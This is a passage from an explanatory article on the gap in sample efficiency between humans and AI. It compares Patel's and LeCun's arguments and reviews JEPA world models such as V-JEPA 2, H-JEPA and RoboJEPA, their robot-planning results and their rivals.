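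Driverless cars have become good without learning in this way. By the end of 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in five American urban areas. The company's own analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, although such crashes are rare and the margin of error is wide. Its cars carry laser sensors, follow detailed maps and can get advice from remote staff. They also stay within areas Waymo has prepared, so they don't yet meet LeCun's demand for a car that can drive everywhere in all conditions.

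Waymo built its system for driving, so this record is little evidence about language models. But it shows that a machine can master a dangerous physical skill while learning it much less efficiently than a teenager. Comparing a machine with a teenager's 20 hours of practice is a fair test of how it learns, though a poor way to predict how well it will eventually drive.

LeCun estimates that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons and a thousand times as many synapses, the connections between neurons. That makes roughly 0.8 trillion synapses, fewer than the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3. A synapse may do more than a parameter, but a shortage of parameters doesn't obviously explain why robots are clumsier than cats.

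### The gap in sample efficiency

The 20 hours are an example of sample efficiency, which Patel defines as how much data a learner needs to see in a field to work in it fluently. In the June 2026 essay where he makes the point about blind people, he argues that models' sample efficiency has hardly improved for several years, and that most of their progress came from more and better data.

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He also gives a higher figure for people that includes what they see and feel, expressed in tokens. Next to LeCun's figures, these produce wildly different ratios:

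| What is counted | Person | Leading model | Model's data as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, to adulthood (Patel) | 200 million tokens | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 100,000 to 1 million |
| All senses, to adulthood (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | The same | 100 to 10,000 |
| Vision, to age four (LeCun) | 115 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes | 0.5 to 0.8 |

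Patel and LeCun both conclude that people learn better than machines, but their arguments conflict. If everything a child sees counts as training data, the child has had as much as the model and is not remarkably efficient. If most of it doesn't matter, as Patel infers from the example of blind people, then children are efficient, but LeCun can't say that text-trained models fail because they lack visual data. The middle row is probably the most reasonable of the three, and it still leaves a large gap.

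Patel argues that evolution could not have given humans the equivalent of a pretrained network, a common explanation of the gap, because the human genome holds at most 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome's 3 billion letters take up only 0.75 gigabytes.) Evolution could have passed on good settings for learning, such as what to pay attention to. It also can't explain why pretrained models need so much practice at each further skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single type of office work, and reinforcement learning can involve hundreds or thousands of attempts at one problem that a student would do once or twice.

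Others expect larger models to close the gap, because they learn more from each token. The Chinchilla formula puts a limit on this. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.081 to its loss above the floor, and its limited data adds 0.075. An infinitely large network would lose nothing to limited size, so it could reach the same loss with so little data that the data alone added 0.156. It would need 188 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, about a seventh as many. Patel, who gets a factor of about ten, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula describes transformers that see each text roughly once, so it does not rule out a better training method for the same kind of network.

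### One learner, many copies

Inefficient learning matters less when a single model can do the work of millions of people. Patel makes this point against his own complaint. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before writing a program would never be worth training, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. Suppose a driving system needs 100 million hours of practice and a teenager needs 20. That would be absurdly wasteful for one car, but across 10 million cars it comes to 10 hours per car, half of what the teenager needs.

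The reply works for tasks that many people share. It is much weaker for knowledge that only one workplace needs, or for a situation nobody has met before, because there is little to practise on and the cost of training is spread over few copies. Patel thinks even software engineering has enough of these problems that he would bet on demand for human engineers being higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

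AI research could be another such case. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to make up for poor sample efficiency with speed and numbers. These systems will also rely on the large human literature about transformers, but will have no textbooks for whatever they invent next. Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow every stage by a similar proportion, perhaps making each take 50% longer, so progress could still accelerate.

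Robots cannot gain as much from speed, because physical practice happens in real time. Ten thousand robots can pool their experience, but someone has to build them and replace what they break. Simulators are faster, but they are least accurate for the cloth and loose objects that give robots the most trouble. A machine that learned most of what it needed from ordinary video would need much less practice, real or simulated.

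## LeCun's alternative: predicting representations and planning with a world model

LeCun designed his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to learn mostly from ordinary video and then use what it has learned to plan. Since 2025, researchers at Meta, AMI Labs and several universities have built versions that control simulated and real robots, so parts of his proposal now have experimental results.

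### How a JEPA learns

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a JEPA learns from video. The training software hides patches of the video. An encoder network turns the visible patches into vectors, while a target encoder does the same for the complete video. A predictor receives the encoder's vectors and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the vectors that the target encoder produced for those patches. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the predictions more accurate.

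The system never has to generate the missing pixels. Including details of the unpredictable leaves in the representation makes its predictions worse, so training pushes the encoder to omit them. The ball's path is predictable, so the encoder can keep it without adding much error.

But the easiest vector to predict is one that never changes. If both encoders output (0, 0) for every video, the predictor can always output (0, 0), and the error is zero although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM can't fail this way because it has to predict actual tokens, which the network can't alter.

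Assran and colleagues prevent collapse by making the target encoder a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each training step, the copy's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the encoder's, and training never adjusts them directly. The encoder therefore can't immediately make its own targets easier. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the theory behind it is limited, because it does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

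Randall Balestriero of Brown University and LeCun proposed a simpler remedy in *LeJEPA* (2025). Their method adds a penalty that is small only if the vectors for different inputs spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The software picks random directions, measures how far each vector extends along them, and compares the results with a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder gives the same value for every input, so the results form a single spike and the penalty is large. They proved that the bell-shaped spread minimises the worst-case error on later tasks, and tested the method on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters.

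Maes and colleagues used this penalty to train a small world model directly from pixels. Their training loss has two terms, the prediction error and the penalty. Only one setting needs tuning, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

### When the encoder forgets the robot

The penalty stops the encoder from producing the same output for every input, but the encoder can still learn a useless representation. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind on DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings in which the room, lighting and objects differ between recordings. The encoder learned to identify the room and ignored the arm. Plans made with it were no better than leaving the arm still.

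Training allows this because the encoder can do well by giving each recording its own vector and using it for every frame. The penalty is small because the vectors can follow a bell curve across recordings. The prediction is perfect because the next vector in a recording is always the same as the last. The encoder drops the arm, as it drops the leaves, because the arm is harder to predict than the wall behind it.

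Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small network that uses two consecutive vectors to infer which movement the robot made between them. The network can't do this if the encoder leaves the arm out of the vectors. But the fix requires a record of the robot's actions, which ordinary video doesn't have.

LeCun is right that much of what a camera records is both unpredictable and irrelevant, but some unpredictable details matter a great deal, which is a serious weakness in his reasoning. A JEPA that predicts a single future has the same averaging problem as a network that predicts a single video frame. When a ball may bounce either way off a post, the JEPA can avoid averaging by leaving the ball's direction out of its vectors, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs that information.

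LeCun's 2022 design gave the predictor an extra input representing which outcome occurs. Most of the recent robot models omit this input and predict a single future. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a JEPA that handles several possible futures but that its developers have tested only in theory and on toy problems.

### Planning with predictions

A JEPA becomes a world model that can plan when its predictor also receives an action, so that it predicts the next state from the current one and a movement of the arm. The usual planning procedure has six steps:

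1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal.
2. Propose a few hundred random sequences of actions.
3. Use the predictor to work out where each sequence would lead.
4. Score each result by its distance from the goal's vectors.
5. Keep the best sequences, propose similar ones and repeat.
6. Carry out the start of the best plan, take a new image and plan again.

To plan, LeWorldModel generates 300 sequences of five steps each, keeps the best 30, and repeats this up to 30 times. This requires up to 45,000 predictions for one plan. Planning still takes less than a second, because the model has only 15 million parameters and represents each frame as a single vector of 192 numbers. DINO-WM, an earlier world model that represents frames in much more detail, takes up to 48 times as long to plan.

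The small model did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into position and slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It also did worse in the simplest test, finding a way between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple environment has too little variety for the encoder's outputs to form a bell curve.

They also found that the model's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place in the middle of a video. When an object suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. LeCun wants this kind of selectivity, at least for tasks in which colour doesn't matter.

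### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept it fixed and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. They used the system, without further training, to control robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID.

They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded robot actions, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to predict the effects of actions. Each laboratory ran ten trials of each task:

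| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% | not reported | 60% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% | not reported | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

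V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose each action, and Cosmos needed four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* describes this as a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2 also considered ten times as many candidate actions, so each prediction took about 1/150 as long. Cosmos had been trained on 20 million hours of video. These are good results for LeCun, but the Cosmos figures come from what Assran and colleagues believe was the first attempt to control a robot with it. Nvidia's engineers might have done better.

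The robots had a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, a person broke the task into steps by supplying three images of the object, first in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The arm succeeded more often at placing a box than at grasping one, even though placing a box requires grasping it, so the scores evidently depend on how each task is set up.

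V-JEPA 2's million hours of video also weaken LeCun's comparison with children. The four-year-old in his comparison has been awake for 16,000 hours, and V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as much video without learning to grasp a box reliably. It used impressively little robot data, 62 hours, but so far JEPA has learned from video much less efficiently than a child.

### Planning at several levels

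Long plans are difficult for these models because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. LeCun proposes planning at several levels of detail to address this.

Zhang and colleagues built such a system by stacking JEPAs. In most of their simulated tests, each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below and has its own vectors. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first predicted state on that route becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to individual movements. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. The upper levels kept track of its position but lost the details of its legs, which swing back and forth too quickly to predict far ahead.

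With one level, the robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts. With three levels it succeeded in 73%, using less computation for planning, and with four in 63%. To reach 73%, the robot needed both better scoring of plans and a journey divided into stages. When Zhang and colleagues had the three-level model plan only at the bottom level but score its plans with the top level's vectors, it succeeded in just 22% of attempts. HWM, an earlier planner that divides the journey into stages but uses the same vectors at every level, succeeded only a little over half as often as the three-level H-JEPA. In the block-pushing test, three levels did worse than two, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough examples for the upper levels.

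Proposing better actions also shortens the search. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a JEPA to suggest likely actions as well as predict their effects, so the planner doesn't waste time on random movements. Compared with earlier JEPAs, this made planning 32 times as fast and raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve touching objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

### Whether JEPA needs scale

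If representations matter more than size, a good JEPA might need little compute. LeWorldModel, which trains on a single chip in a few hours, shows that this is true for simple simulated worlds. Larger experiments suggest that JEPAs for the real world need scale, much as LLMs do.

Assran and colleagues raised V-JEPA 2's average score on six tests of recognising actions and objects by 4 points, to 88.2%, by using more video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution, each of which helped. In *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues measured a scaling law. They kept the encoder fixed and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. A formula fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones.

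In simulation, new abilities appeared as training compute grew:

| Ability | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | about 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Moving it while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Reaching around an obstacle | from about 10²¹ FLOP |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10²² FLOP |

Training methods also mattered. At first, larger models were not reliably better at reaching around the obstacle. Zholus and colleagues had trained them to predict only two steps ahead from their own output. When they raised this to ten steps and added higher-resolution video, performance improved steadily with compute. The new method was more efficient than the old one only above about 10²¹ FLOP, so this improvement also depends on scale.

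Data may be the tighter limit. With the original recipe, the fitted formula for real robots gives an error of about 0.26 at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³, close to the floor of 0.218. The longer predictions lowered the floor, but Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need larger and more varied robot datasets. LLM developers face much the same problem with text.

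The largest of these training runs took 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of GPT-3's compute and about a ten-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Supporters of JEPA can reasonably say that nobody has trained it with comparable compute, but in doing so they accept that compute matters. LeCun's dispute with the LLM developers is therefore mostly about what to scale, and his approach fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson well, since it combines learning with search.

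### World models that generate video

Other developers build world models that produce images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second. Danijar Hafner led the work on the Dreamer models, which train an agent inside a world model. Dreamer 4 learned to predict Minecraft from recorded play, then practised inside its own predictions with reinforcement learning. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game itself. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which makes it a far longer task than any JEPA has completed. However, Dreamer needs a reward for each task, whereas a JEPA can plan towards any goal for which it has an image.

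World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The company, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, says that Atlas improves with more training compute and that world models like it can help robots plan.

LeCun thinks researchers doing this work mistake a realistic picture for an understanding of what will happen. He told computer vision researchers in September 2026 that predicting pixels is a false problem, 雷峰网 reports. His colleague Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued in July that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Their best evidence so far is the comparison with Cosmos, in which generating video made planning much slower but no more accurate.

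There are good replies in defence of generators. Many, including Cosmos, already predict compressed vectors and convert them into pixels afterwards. Unlike a JEPA's, these vectors must contain enough information to redraw the scene. This takes more compute, but a model that has to redraw a robot arm can't easily omit the arm from its vectors, as the encoder trained on DROID did. A generator can also produce several possible futures instead of averaging them. And people can watch its predictions and spot mistakes, whereas Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate image generator to see what RoboJEPA was predicting.

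Speed is also a weaker objection than it was, because Genie 3 generates video in real time. But planning requires predicting hundreds of possible futures for each decision, so JEPA probably keeps an advantage there. A fair test would be to train both kinds of model on the same video with the same compute and have them control the same robot.

### Robots that start from language models

JEPA's other main rival is the vision-language-action model, which developers usually make by training a vision-language model to output robot movements. Zholus and colleagues ran two of these, both from the company Physical Intelligence, alongside RoboJEPA on a real arm:

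| Success rate | π₀-FAST | π₀.₅ | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 22% | 5% | 67% |
| Lift an object | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick up and place an object | 40% | 53% | 27% |

RoboJEPA received one image of the finished task, while the other models received a written instruction. Zholus and colleagues therefore present the numbers as context rather than as a direct comparison. They suspect that π₀.₅ failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data, a problem that a goal image avoids. But the vision-language-action models were better at the hardest task, and telling a robot what to do is usually easier than showing it a photograph of the result. RoboJEPA's 27% is also far below V-JEPA 2's 65 to 80% on similar tasks, which suggests that the intermediate images had helped V-JEPA 2 a lot.

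Some researchers use JEPA to improve how language models represent the physical world rather than to replace those models. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one system that uses a JEPA world model to pretrain a vision-language-action model and another that feeds JEPA's video features into existing ones. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system set records among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests.

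### JEPA for text

VL-JEPA, a December 2025 model from Meta and academic partners, takes an image or video and predicts a vector for the meaning of the answer, so "the lamp went off" and "the room went dark" can count as nearly the same prediction. A small decoder turns the vector into words only when text is needed. In a controlled comparison using the same vision encoder and data, VL-JEPA did better than ordinary token prediction with half as many trainable parameters. On four tests of visual question answering, it roughly matched older vision-language models, but not the leading ones.

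*ControlJEPA* (2026) cites two papers by Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero that deal only with text. In *LLM-JEPA*, they train a language model to predict the vector of one version of a text from another version, such as the vector of a piece of code from its English description. This improved results on several small benchmarks. But they keep next-token prediction and add the JEPA objective to it, so the result is still an LLM, though a better-trained one. Their second paper, *Semantic Tube Prediction*, also aims to make LLMs learn from less data. If such methods work at scale, they would improve LLMs, which LeCun expects to fade away.

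### What AMI Labs has produced

H-JEPA is the clearest example of AMI Labs' own research. According to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), all five of its authors identify themselves as AMI researchers, whereas most earlier papers by the company's staff had ties to previous employers. French Tech Journal also counts RoboJEPA among AMI's achievements, but Zholus and colleagues did that work at Meta and Canadian universities. Mahmoud Assran, a senior author on RoboJEPA, has since joined AMI. Balestriero has applied JEPA to financial data, and other researchers have tested it for driving.

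AMI has said little about products. Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, told a conference in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

As of December 2026, no published JEPA is close to the leading LLMs in general ability. None can write a large program or prove a new theorem, and the robot results cover short tasks with one arm at a table. LeCun could answer that his models are for the physical world, but language models have begun to control robots too, and nobody has published a test of the best of them against a JEPA on the same tasks. H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot. For DROID, Zhang and colleagues only compared its planned movements with a human operator's, and they say the next step is a test on a real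 robot.
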